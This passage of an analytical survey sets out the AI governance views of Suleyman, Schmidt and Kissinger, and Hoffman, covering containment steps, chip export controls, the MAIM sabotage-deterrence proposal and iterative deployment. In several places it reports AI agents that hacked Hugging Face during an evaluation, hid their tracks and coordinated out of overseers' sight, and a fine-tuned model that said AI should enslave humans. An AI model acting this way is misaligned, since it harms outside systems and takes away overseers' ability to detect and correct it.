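The final chapter sets out ten steps, which move outward from the few people who build the technology to the public. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs go through each step in *AI's Wave*, their 2024 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

| Step | What Suleyman wants | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | An "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, a minimum share of research budgets for safety, a reliable off switch | Developers and their funders |
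| 2. Audits | Outside checks, including deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults | Independent testers |
| 3. Choke points | Control over scarce supplies such as advanced chips, to buy time | Governments and a few suppliers |
| 4. Makers | Critics who help to build the technology | Engineers and critics |
| 5. Businesses | Companies that combine profit with a social purpose | Founders and investors |
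| 6. Governments | States that build technology themselves, license the most powerful systems and tax automation | National governments |
| 7. Alliances | An international agreement comparable to the nuclear treaties | Governments acting together |
| 8. Culture | Open reporting of failures | Scientists and engineers |
| 9. Movements | Popular pressure for containment | Citizens |
| 10. Coherence | Measures that reinforce one another | All of the above |

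Suleyman presents these proposals as groundwork, not a complete plan. Several depend on assumptions that he leaves unstated. Peter McCluskey, in *Book review* on the online forum LessWrong, likens the proposed openness about failure to how the world learns from plane crashes. He points out that this works only if AI failures become more serious gradually, so that people can learn from the small ones. He also doubts the advice that critics should help advance AI, because it makes sense only if that is the best way to influence the technology, and he finds that Suleyman doesn't give enough reason to think so.

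### Slowing development at choke points

The third step is the easiest to examine because governments have tried a version of it. Training a leading AI system takes many thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of companies also own most of the world's large cloud data centres. A government can supervise a few firms with enormous factories far more easily than it could inspect every programmer. survival8 (2026), a blog that summarizes the chapter, names rare earth minerals as another resource with few suppliers and American limits on chip exports to China as the leading example of this step.

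The United States imposed broad limits of this kind in October 2022. It could give orders to Nvidia directly, but it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict the sale of chipmaking machines, and both agreed in 2023. To slow AI as a whole, the same governments would also have to limit their own companies, perhaps by rationing chips or licensing large training runs. The 2022 rules were meant to hold back China, and American laboratories went on buying all the chips they could get.

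How long such a policy delays a country depends partly on how fast AI methods improve. Suppose the controls leave a country with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and better methods halve the power needed for a given result every year. The country can then reach that result two years late. If the power needed halves every six months instead, the delay is one year. In either case, the delay is useful only if people use it for safety research, audits or negotiations, so the third step achieves little without the others.

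Smugglers also get around the controls by moving chips through third countries, and companies can rent computing power abroad. A country that can't buy chips has more reason to learn to make them. It may also have choke points of its own. China, for example, refines most of the world's rare earths and began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025. Chip companies lose sales under the controls, and they press their governments to relax the rules.

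Chip controls have a more basic weakness against the people Suleyman fears most. Training a model takes a vast number of chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. Once somebody publishes or steals a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, a small group can use it without owning a data centre. Chip controls therefore slow the most advanced developers but do much less to stop existing abilities from spreading, and they hardly affect a biologist with a bench-top DNA synthesiser.

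Suleyman also wants limits on the copying of weights, but McCluskey can't see how to enforce them without drastic restrictions on where anyone may use a model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, in a review that esse reproduces, objects to the aim itself, because many experts think wide distribution is the best way to find a system's faults. Suleyman claims only that the third step can slow the wave "for some period of time and in some areas".

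### What the critics objected to

Mitcham and Fuchs think professional historians would call the wave metaphor simplistic. It makes resistance look hopeless, because a wave arrives whether or not anyone wants it, but people at technology companies, including Suleyman, have decided what to build. His argument doesn't depend on the metaphor, though, because it rests on the motives of companies and states. He also writes that everything about a technology depends on chance and local circumstances, although this is hard to reconcile with his talk of inevitability.

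Mitcham and Fuchs make a stronger objection to the "Apollo program". They borrow it from the economist Richard Nelson, who contrasted putting a man on the moon with lifting people out of poverty. Everyone could agree on when Apollo had succeeded, but people disagree about what would count as solving poverty, and the problem changes as they work on it. Mitcham and Fuchs think an international programme for AI safety would be more like poverty. McCluskey has a related worry. Because nobody agrees on how to tell an AI what goals to follow, one big project might settle on a poor method and discourage better ones. He also gives the best reply, which is that some parts of the field do have an agreed aim, such as interpretability, the attempt to work out what a system is doing from its internal workings. A large programme could pay for that research and leave the disputed questions to many smaller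 teams.

Suleyman often writes about what "we" need to do. Mitcham and Fuchs find that the word can mean the two authors, AI researchers, scientists in general, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman acknowledges the problem, writing that no functional "we" exists and that people should build one, but this doesn't make the task easier. Mitcham and Fuchs ask what country or international body could detect a dangerous AI project and stop it, and whether Suleyman is guilty of pessimism aversion himself. A defender could point to nuclear inspection, which rival states set up during the Cold War without agreeing on much else, although uranium is easier for inspectors to count than copies of a program.

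Worley thinks the book overstates the threat from both AI and synthetic biology. He complains that Suleyman dwells on total surveillance and corporate empires and neglects the chance that societies will adapt gradually. He also calls most of the steps grandiose and largely unattainable. Suleyman concedes much of the criticism of his steps, but he could answer that a serious chance of disaster is enough to justify a warning. Later events have also supported his concern about autonomy. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. The attack provides little evidence about whether states will crumble, so Worley's doubts about that part of the book remain reasonable.

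McCluskey has the opposite complaint, that Suleyman is vague about what failure would look like. The book mentions the collapse of the geopolitical order and, much later, an existential risk to the species, but its tone is calmer than either would suggest. Suleyman also advises against letting AI improve itself or act autonomously, but only in one sentence. The vagueness is defensible, since nobody knows how such systems will fail and the book does describe some specific dangers, including home-made pathogens and attacks on hospitals. The brief treatment of self-improvement is harder to excuse. The argument about superintelligence depends on it, so readers need to know whether banning it matters more than, say, banning AI in election campaigns.

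In *The Coming Wave book review*, Andrew Gregory gives Suleyman's book seven out of ten and calls it "ultimately unconvincing". He finds no reason to think AI more dangerous than many earlier technologies. He also argues that Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the complete removal of a technology when he says it never works, but something close to regulation when he recommends it. Gregory says regulation has often worked, citing cars, guns, chemical weapons and even crossbows.

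Suleyman's definition covers both meanings, so he didn't exactly swap one for the other. But Gregory is right that the record looks hopeless only by the stricter standard. Governments phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, for example, though it helped that few companies made them and substitutes existed. The best answer to Gregory is that regulators made cars safer over decades by learning from crashes that each killed a few people, and that method fails if a single accident can kill millions, as an engineered virus might. The two men's real disagreement is over whether AI by itself carries a risk that large, and the book gives more evidence that AI will be powerful than that a single AI accident could kill millions.

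### The favourable reviews

Many reviewers were more impressed. Giansiracusa praised the book for looking at the social and economic setting of technology instead of Hollywood robots, and for offering concrete proposals. He also liked Suleyman's rejection of the extreme libertarianism of some technology investors. But he thought Suleyman took exponential progress for granted and wrote about his own efforts to raise the alarm while leaving out many people who had done so for years, including several women. Winter called the book accessible and informative, and recommended it to librarians who want to understand how AI has developed.

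In December 2024, Bill Gates said he recommended *The Coming Wave* more than any other book on AI, including to heads of state, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'*. He especially valued its coverage of biotechnology, which Worley found thin and Gregory considered an afterthought. The publisher seems to have decided that AI was the main selling point. The original subtitle was about technology, power and the century's greatest dilemma, but the edition with a new afterword is subtitled "AI, Power, and Our Future", according to its Apple Books listing, *The Coming Wave*.

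Unlike the endorsements for *Scary Smart*, Suleyman's include several from people with relevant expertise. On the website's *Praise for The Coming Wave* page, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the book "a practical and optimistic road map", and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, calls it meticulously researched. The page also includes Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, and Eric Schmidt. Such a page naturally leaves out critics. Despite many doubts, McCluskey gave the book four stars for seriously trying to convince ordinary readers that big changes were close.

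### Humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had previously barred the company from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the team as a bid to catch up in an expensive race. Suleyman insisted on limits, telling Albergotti (2025) in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".

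*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes very advanced AI that works on particular problems, stays under human control and has little freedom to act by itself. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors solved about 20 per cent, but they worked without reference books or colleagues, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital.

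Suleyman's preference for narrow systems follows from his book, where he wrote that a general technology is much harder to contain than one with a single task. But the first use he lists in the essay is a companion for everyone that would help people learn, work and feel supported, and few products could be more general. He also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He described this competitive pressure in the book, and his only answer to it is coordination between companies and governments.

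The essay addresses the omission McCluskey complained of. Suleyman now treats self-improvement as the central danger, because people would have to contain a constantly changing system forever. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. Around the time of the book, he thought AI pursuing its own aims would become a real concern in perhaps eight to twelve years.

Suleyman now uses "containment" more narrowly than he did in the book, where it meant a society's power over a technology. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports a January 2026 post in which he uses it to mean the ability to set limits on an AI system and restrict its agency. He contrasts this with alignment, which he thinks amounts to "asking nicely" on its own. The distinction is useful, since a system that can't reach the internet can't attack anything there,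 whatever its goals. But containment in this sense leaves out much of the ten steps. A company could contain every system in its own laboratory while the technology spread freely elsewhere.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, blurs Suleyman's distinction between containment and alignment. The company's models must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning, and must fail at a task if completing it would break a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would use the code to train its models. Rules learned in training count as alignment by his definition, because they hold only if the training works. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* mentions other measures that are closer to containment, such as independent checks and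 thresholds for computing power.

The code also describes Microsoft's models as "not conscious". Two days after the code's release, Suleyman criticized Anthropic for leaving that question open in the constitution it wrote for Claude. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that an AI which believes its rights are under attack could become impossible to control. In the book, he had set consciousness aside because he held that only what a system can do matters. The new argument is partly consistent with that, because it concerns how a belief affects behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that models behave worse after training on documents about badly behaved AI, which makes an effect of this kind plausible. TecnoAndroid reports that Suleyman told an interviewer his claim was a hypothesis that needs experiments. He states much more firmly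 that AIs are not conscious, but showing that the contrary belief is dangerous would not prove this.

In December 2025 Suleyman promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. *The Coming Wave* implies that one company's promise can't contain a technology, because its rivals will carry on. Suleyman has since told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for laboratories to coordinate by disclosing their models' abilities to responsible third parties, which resembles the audits in his second step. He was cautious about a proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies permanently, because nobody had yet identified a neutral body, defined its work, set a starting date or agreed on the details with regulators.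 He also declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in a safety pact that other companies were discussing.

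## Eric Schmidt's case for managing AI between states

Eric Schmidt would leave the control of advanced AI mainly to governments, above all those of the United States and China. He developed this view with Henry Kissinger, who had written about nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Their two books on the subject begin with the problem that people increasingly rely on answers from AI that they can't explain. This becomes a military problem when a government can't predict what its own AI will do and knows even less about its rival's.

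### Answers without explanations

*The Age of AI* starts from cases where AI found something people had missed. Hachette Book Group's page for the book lists a program that won at chess with moves no grandmaster had conceived, another that discovered an antibiotic, and AI pilots that beat experienced human pilots in simulated dogfights.

The antibiotic is the clearest example. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on the structures of about 2,300 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network then ranked some 6,000 compounds that chemists had developed for other purposes. One highly ranked compound looked quite unlike existing antibiotics, and in tests it killed several kinds of bacteria that resist standard drugs. The researchers named it halicin. They had not programmed the network with rules about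 what makes a molecule deadly to bacteria, and its output did not explain why halicin ranked highly.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher think such results change what it means to know something. They compare the change to the Enlightenment, when Western thinkers came to rely on reason instead of religion. But this time, according to PrometheusRoot's *The Age of AI*, a summary of the book, people have no dominant philosophy to push back against. Nye (2021), a political scientist who had also written about nuclear strategy, took the book's main warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason.

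Halicin also shows a weakness in this argument. The same researchers found laboratory evidence that it kills bacteria by upsetting the chemical balance across their membranes, which the bacteria need to produce energy. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. People can often test a machine's answer without knowing how the machine reached it, but war gives them fewer chances to do so, because no general can rerun a real battle to find out whether a machine's advice was good. When an AI beat an F-16 pilot by five rounds to nil in August 2020, it did so in a simulator that gave it perfect information about the other aircraft's position.

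Reviewers interested in politics and defence liked the book. Nye called it fascinating. Air University Press' *The Age of AI* did too, and praised it for asking how AI will change human experience. The Economist, as quoted by Hachette Book Group, welcomed "a salutary warning to handle this technology with care". But Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I* calls it a "stolid and unimaginative primer". The psychologist Kumar thought people who know little about AI could learn much from it. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a primer can be useful to newcomers even if other readers find it dull.

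### The choice in *Genesis*

*Genesis*, by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, appeared in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. It turns from what machines know to what happens when people depend on them. One chapter begins with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) retells the story: the Aztecs seem to have mistaken the Spaniards for gods, and their emperor met them, took their advice and became their hostage before the Spaniards took over. Many historians now think later writers made up the part about the gods. This version also omits the Spaniards' tens of thousands of local allies. If the conquest is a parable about AI, the fuller history would suggest watching for people who side with the machines.

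In the strategy chapter of *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) ask how people should live beside machines that outperform them: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" (quoted in PrometheusRoot's *Genesis*). People could try to keep up by linking their brains to computers or altering their own biology, or they could teach machines to understand and respect human values. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the three men caution against changing people in these ways and favour teaching the machines. They want developers to align artificial general intelligence with human values before it surpasses human intelligence, according to the same report.

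They base this preference on human dignity, which they trace to people's vulnerability, their mortality and their freedom to make moral choices. By their definition, an AI has no dignity because it is not born, does not die and feels no fear, and they suggest treating AIs "like literary characters". Peter McCluskey calls this confused in his review for Bayesian Investor (2024). The definition does settle the matter too easily, because if dignity requires birth and death, no discovery about what an AI experiences could count in its favour.

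Kissinger and his co-authors admit that making machines more human raises the question of whose values to teach, since moral, legal and religious rules differ between cultures. They consider this harder than the engineering, but that is doubtful. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it began to say that AI should enslave humans, although it had not been trained to say this. Governments could agree completely on which values to teach a machine and still lack a reliable way to teach them.

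Critics received *Genesis* less warmly than its predecessor. Kirkus Reviews found "astute if often oddball insights" in the book and a worshipful tribute to Kissinger. Coleman (2025) was much more favourable in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a review for the journal American Diplomacy. He valued the combination of a statesman with two technologists and singled out their treatment of AI as a force that could upend the balance of power between states. McCluskey thought the authors had either overestimated the potential of brain-computer links or underestimated how fast AI was advancing, but he still considered the book somewhat important. The book refers to Bostrom and Yudkowsky without attacking them, and he expected Kissinger's reputation to make some political and military leaders take their concerns more seriously.

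Barnes & Noble's listing for the book includes praise from Satya Nadella and from the political scientist Graham Allison, who commends the book's use of lessons from the nuclear age. Both had ties to the book's authors. Allison had written an article on AI arms control with Kissinger in 2023, and Nadella runs Microsoft, from which Mundie retired.

### What arms control could count

Schmidt compares AI with nuclear weapons mainly to argue for diplomacy. In remarks reported in Lrytas' *JAV ir Kinija kuria kai ką baisiau nei branduolinį ginklą* (2022), he said that China and the United States would soon need an AI deterrence treaty, much as the nuclear powers had agreed to ban tests. He recalled that in the 1960s countries had built a world without "surprises". For example, a state that announces a missile test in advance makes its rival less likely to mistake the test for an attack. Schmidt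 feared that without similar rules for AI, each side would see the other preparing something and assume the worst. He complained that nobody was working on such limits.

Lrytas also reports Vice magazine's objection that AI is far less destructive than nuclear weapons. That was true of AI in 2022, but it doesn't affect Schmidt's point about surprises, because governments can also misread preparations for a cyberattack. A larger problem with the comparison concerns the conditions that made nuclear treaties workable.

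Nuclear treaties covered large objects that people could count, such as silos, submarines and bombers. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers on each side, and the New START treaty of 2010 capped American and Russian arsenals at 1,550 deployed warheads each. By contrast, a trained AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. Governments can count the data centres and advanced chips that developers need to train a leading model, but people can use the same chips to forecast the weather or design a weapon.

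The nuclear powers could also check each other's claims. Satellites photographed launch sites, and New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its computers are doing. Inspectors would need access to records that companies and armies keep secret, a difficulty Joy foresaw in 2000. Researchers are working on partial solutions, such as chips that report their location.

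Finally, nuclear arsenals changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up, but only barely. The talks that led to the 1972 agreement took two and a half years. During that time, the Americans began putting several warheads on each missile, which the agreement's limit on launchers did not prevent. If negotiators had started equally long talks on AI when ChatGPT came out, they would have finished in mid-2025. By then, companies were selling systems that could write and run software largely by themselves, which the early ChatGPT could not do.

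*The Age of AI* acknowledges much of this. It notes that railways serve both armies and merchants but don't destroy cities, that nuclear technology can destroy cities but needs complicated plants that governments can guard, and that hunting rifles are everywhere but can't decide a war. It raises the concern that AI could be useful to civilians, easy to spread and hugely destructive all at once. It also describes a threat to deterrence, which works only if each side knows roughly what the other could do. A government can parade its missiles, but if it reveals how it would break into a rival's network, the rival can fix the weakness.

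Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher therefore ask first for measures that don't depend on counting. Leaders of rival states should talk regularly about the kinds of conflict they want to avoid, check their own nuclear warning systems for faults, and find ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a modest step of this kind in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, though neither promised inspections. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, from September 2026, reports that the two governments remained far apart on AI in general. Xi had warned of a "loss of control", but Chinese officials saw calls to slow down as an American attempt to stay ahead, and senior American politicians argued that regulation would let China win the AI race.

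### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed a way to restrain the AI race without waiting for states to trust each other. In the abstract, reprinted by SoylentNews, they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states respond with preventive sabotage when a rival makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They combine it with economic and military competition and with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

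Their reasoning begins with the feedback loop in which AI designs better AI. If one country fully automated AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until it could overpower everyone else, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would never do this, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system. So they would have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeded. They would also be able to, because leading AI projects depend on huge, conspicuous data centres and poorly protected networks. A government that expected sabotage would then be more reluctant to start such a project.

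In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes how the sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks on training runs to cut cables and damaged power connections, and then to missile strikes or even a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. The milder attacks are meant to serve as warnings and give the two sides time to negotiate.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could still strike back. But MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished, rather than punishing an attack afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and say their scheme does not depend on retaliation. Schmidt and his co-authors are less careful in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their version for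 general readers in TIME. They say the United States must make clear that a dangerous rival project "will provoke retaliation", and they recommend expanding American cyberattack capabilities, which sounds more like a plan for American advantage than for mutual restraint.

The paper also warned the United States against a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, arguing that rivals would respond with sabotage or a race of their own. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, an AI programme that it compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) cites Schmidt's paper against this policy.

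### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether MAIM would deter anyone. They point out that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage adds little reason to stop.

Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 points and stopping at zero, and expects sabotage to succeed nine times in ten. If failure is no worse than stopping, racing is still worth 10 points on average. The threat of sabotage deters the government only if failure is more than about 11 points worse than stopping, whether through wasted money, lost time or the risk of war.

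In a reply written without Schmidt, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on racing. Such a state would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would leave less for research. Rivals could reserve their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, above all fully automated AI research, and so push the state towards safer ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected this response.

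The reply answers part of the objection, since the expense and the growing risk of war do make failure worse than stopping. Whether that is enough to deter a government depends on how much it wants to win, which its rivals can only guess. Much of the reply also defends sabotage as a way to delay a rival, which is a weaker claim than saying that the threat of sabotage deters one.

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

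| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow very quickly | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China delays the US by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | It could not trust American promises | It would fear a war, and no clear line tells it when to act |
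| The US backs down | 60% | Its public would want to avoid a world war | It could move its projects into protected sites |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to small changes, since raising each estimate to 80 per cent would double it. Still, 25 per cent is low for something that Schmidt and his co-authors say already describes the situation of the AI powers.

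MAIM also requires states to leave their AI projects open to attack, so *Superintelligence Strategy* discourages heavy protection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects could withstand hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. But weak security also makes AI easier to steal, and so harder to keep away from rogue actors. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since proposed almost the reverse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call for a more resilient AI industry. Like Schmidt, they draw on the Cold War, but they take the opposite lesson from it, that weapons able to survive a first strike reduced the pressure to shoot first.

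### Rivalry as the starting point

Schmidt disagrees with Gawdat about who must act. In 2021 Gawdat dismissed treaties because somebody would always cheat, and he turned to the public instead. Schmidt expects cheating too, but he wants governments to watch for it and to be able to stop it. MAIM is an attempt to change the prisoner's dilemma by making a state worse off if it goes ahead alone. Ordinary readers can't inspect a data centre or negotiate with Beijing, although the publisher's description of *Genesis* on OverDrive says the book prepares "the decisionmakers of today—that is, all of us".

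Suleyman, like Schmidt, relies on states, but he regards their rivalry as one of the main obstacles to containment and says that fear of a rival drives the race. Schmidt thinks rivalry is permanent and any plan has to use it, and his own is meant to restrain the race through that same fear. He still wants the United States to win. Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that in October 2026 he said China was about six months behind but America was "already losing" because Chinese companies give their models away. It also notes that he is an investor in Anthropic.

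Free models are also a problem for his strategy. A government can threaten a rival's data centre, but that doesn't stop people around the world from using a model they have already downloaded. To counter small groups that might misuse such models, Schmidt and his co-authors rely instead on controlling chips and guarding model weights, much as Suleyman does.

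## Former executives who argue that fear is the greater mistake

Reid Hoffman thinks people have more to lose by shunning AI than by using it. In *Superagency*, written with the journalist Greg Beato, he grants that some people could use AI to do harm, but argues that people make it safer by using it widely and fixing what goes wrong. Kai-Fu Lee also plays down the fear that machines will rebel, although he is far more pessimistic than Hoffman about jobs. Zack Kass, who once led OpenAI's work to bring its products to customers, is more optimistic than either.

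### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

Hoffman sorts opinion about AI into four camps. As Knowledge at Wharton summarizes them, doomers see AI as a threat to human existence and want to stop it, while gloomers think it is inevitable and will eliminate jobs. Zoomers want to develop it as fast as possible. Hoffman calls himself a bloomer, meaning he wants to move ahead but slow down now and then.

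Labels such as "doomer" confuse how dangerous someone thinks AI is with how fast they think people should build it, so neither Suleyman nor Schmidt fits a single camp. Suleyman fears engineered pandemics as much as doomers do, but he rejects a general halt to AI development and founded an AI company with Hoffman. Schmidt wants the United States to win the AI race, even though he thinks the race could end in disaster.

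Hoffman believes that most fears about AI are really about losing agency, the ability to make choices and influence one's own life. He argues that new technologies usually increase agency, and that people gain again when those around them have the same tools. In a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), he gives the example of a car, which takes its owner places but also lets a doctor visit a sick child. He calls this combined gain "superagency". He told Fast Company Middle East that agency "changes" for the driver of a horse-drawn carriage, a word that understates the loss of a trade.

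His best moral argument is that delaying AI also harms people. He expects every smartphone to have a medical assistant that is better than today's average family doctor and costs under $5 an hour to run. Many people can't see a doctor at all, and he holds the present generation responsible for whatever they suffer while they wait. This is a good reason to hurry with medical assistants, but a weaker one to hurry with every more powerful general system. The two are hard to separate, however, when companies build the assistants on general models.

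### Technologies that people once feared

*What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the introduction to Hoffman and Beato's book, describes the opposition to the printing press, the power loom, the telephone and the camera. Critics of the early car complained that bachelors were saving up for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 Time magazine reported labour experts' fears that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", and a few years later congressional subcommittees asked whether mainframe computers threatened free will. Hoffman and Beato point out that American unemployment is now lower than it was in 1961.

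These cases show that people often fear new technologies, but not that the fears were groundless. Fifteenth-century critics said printing would spread heresy and weaken the clergy, and it did both. Hoffman himself told his audience at the Council that nearly a century of religious war followed. By Hoffman and Beato's own account, the experts of 1961 expected permanent unemployment only if business, unions and government failed to intervene. Congress passed a retraining law the next year. That law was too small to explain decades of job growth, but the experts had not made the unconditional prediction that the story attributes to them.

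The list also leaves out technologies that people feared too little, such as asbestos, which builders used for decades, and leaded petrol. Hoffman and Beato do address the objection that AI is different because it may come to act on its own. They answer that both pessimists and optimists are bad at predicting the future, which is true but isn't a reason for optimism.

### Wide use as a test

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato (2025) argue for "iterative deployment", a term they borrow from OpenAI. A company releases a system while it is still imperfect, watches how people use it, corrects the faults and releases a better version. They prefer this to a master plan because the company can change course when new evidence arrives, and they even call one chapter "Innovation is Safety". They also want billions of people to have access, so that experts and regulators don't decide for everyone else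 what the technology is for.

One argument for wide use is that it reveals faults too rare for testers to find reliably. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, testers who hold 100,000 conversations have about a one in ten chance of seeing it. If 100 million people each hold one conversation a day, about 100 of them will see it on the first day. The public will also try things that no tester would think of. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it to the public, although users' ratings had helped to cause the flattery.

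Hoffman's favourite precedent is the car. Manufacturers sold cars, people saw what went wrong, and the government eventually required seat belts over the industry's objections. He therefore sees regulation as part of the process, provided it responds to actual harms rather than every harm someone can imagine.

But the process was slow. According to *Policy Partnerships*, a chapter of the business book *Intended Consequences*, the number of cars in the United States rose from 200,000 to 2.5 million in the 1910s, yet 28 states still didn't require a driving licence in 1930. Federal rules made seat belts standard in new cars only in 1968, by which time road accidents had killed more than a million Americans. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), an essay that borrows its title from Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, draws the opposite lesson to Hoffman's. It argues that industries have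 wrongly warned before that rules would destroy innovation, so the burden of proof should now fall on those who trust the market.

The system that eventually emerged is closer to Hoffman's ideal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents it as an example of how rules can support both safety and new technology. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect appears later. Recalls work because owners can bring their cars back, but nobody can recall an AI model from people who have downloaded its weights. Hoffman recognizes this problem. Despite spending eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, he is wary of publishing model weights because someone could adapt them to give advice on making anthrax.

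### Harms that use reveals too late

Wide use of a product can correct a fault only if people notice the fault, the early damage is tolerable, and somebody can still change the product. Some harms meet these conditions much better than others.

| Harm | How people would find out | Would correction come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and false answers | Users complain | Usually, because the company can change the model |
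| Unfair decisions about loans or insurance | Someone compares many cases | Partly, if outsiders can see the records |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Employment figures change over months or years | Too late for some of the people affected |
| Help with a biological weapon | Possibly through an attack | No |
| An AI that conceals what it is doing | Perhaps not through ordinary use | Only if people can still shut it down |

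Public testing does more harm than good when the fault is grave enough. Finding a fault this way is worth a hundred rude answers on the first day, but not a hundred sets of working instructions for a pathogen. Hoffman accepts this. He told the Council that if he were in charge of regulation, he would begin by guarding against rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might take down the power grid. He would leave most other problems to monitoring and discussion. He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI for pressing companies to make security plans and attack their own systems to find faults. These exceptions make his position much more defensible than "innovation is safety", and much closer to Suleyman's.

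Concealment is harder to deal with, because nobody knows in advance what to guard against. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated unnoticed through message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. This happened during an evaluation inside OpenAI, so the harm reached outsiders before the public could test the system. In September the company limited the initial release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Hoffman could call this iterative deployment with a smaller first step, but then selected customers do the early testing, not the public.

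A system that improves itself might leave people no time to correct it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people could lose control of such a system. Hoffman thinks it is "not at all clear" that superintelligence will arrive. His confidence depends on that judgement, because experience with today's chatbots cannot show that people could correct a machine far more capable than themselves.

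He also told the Council that academics who find the scale of AI frightening don't understand how scale works. That can't be true of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he feared no one was prepared.

Developing AI too quickly might even defeat Hoffman's own purpose. John Thornhill argues in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. Nuclear power faced a similar reaction after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

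### What reviewers made of *Superagency*

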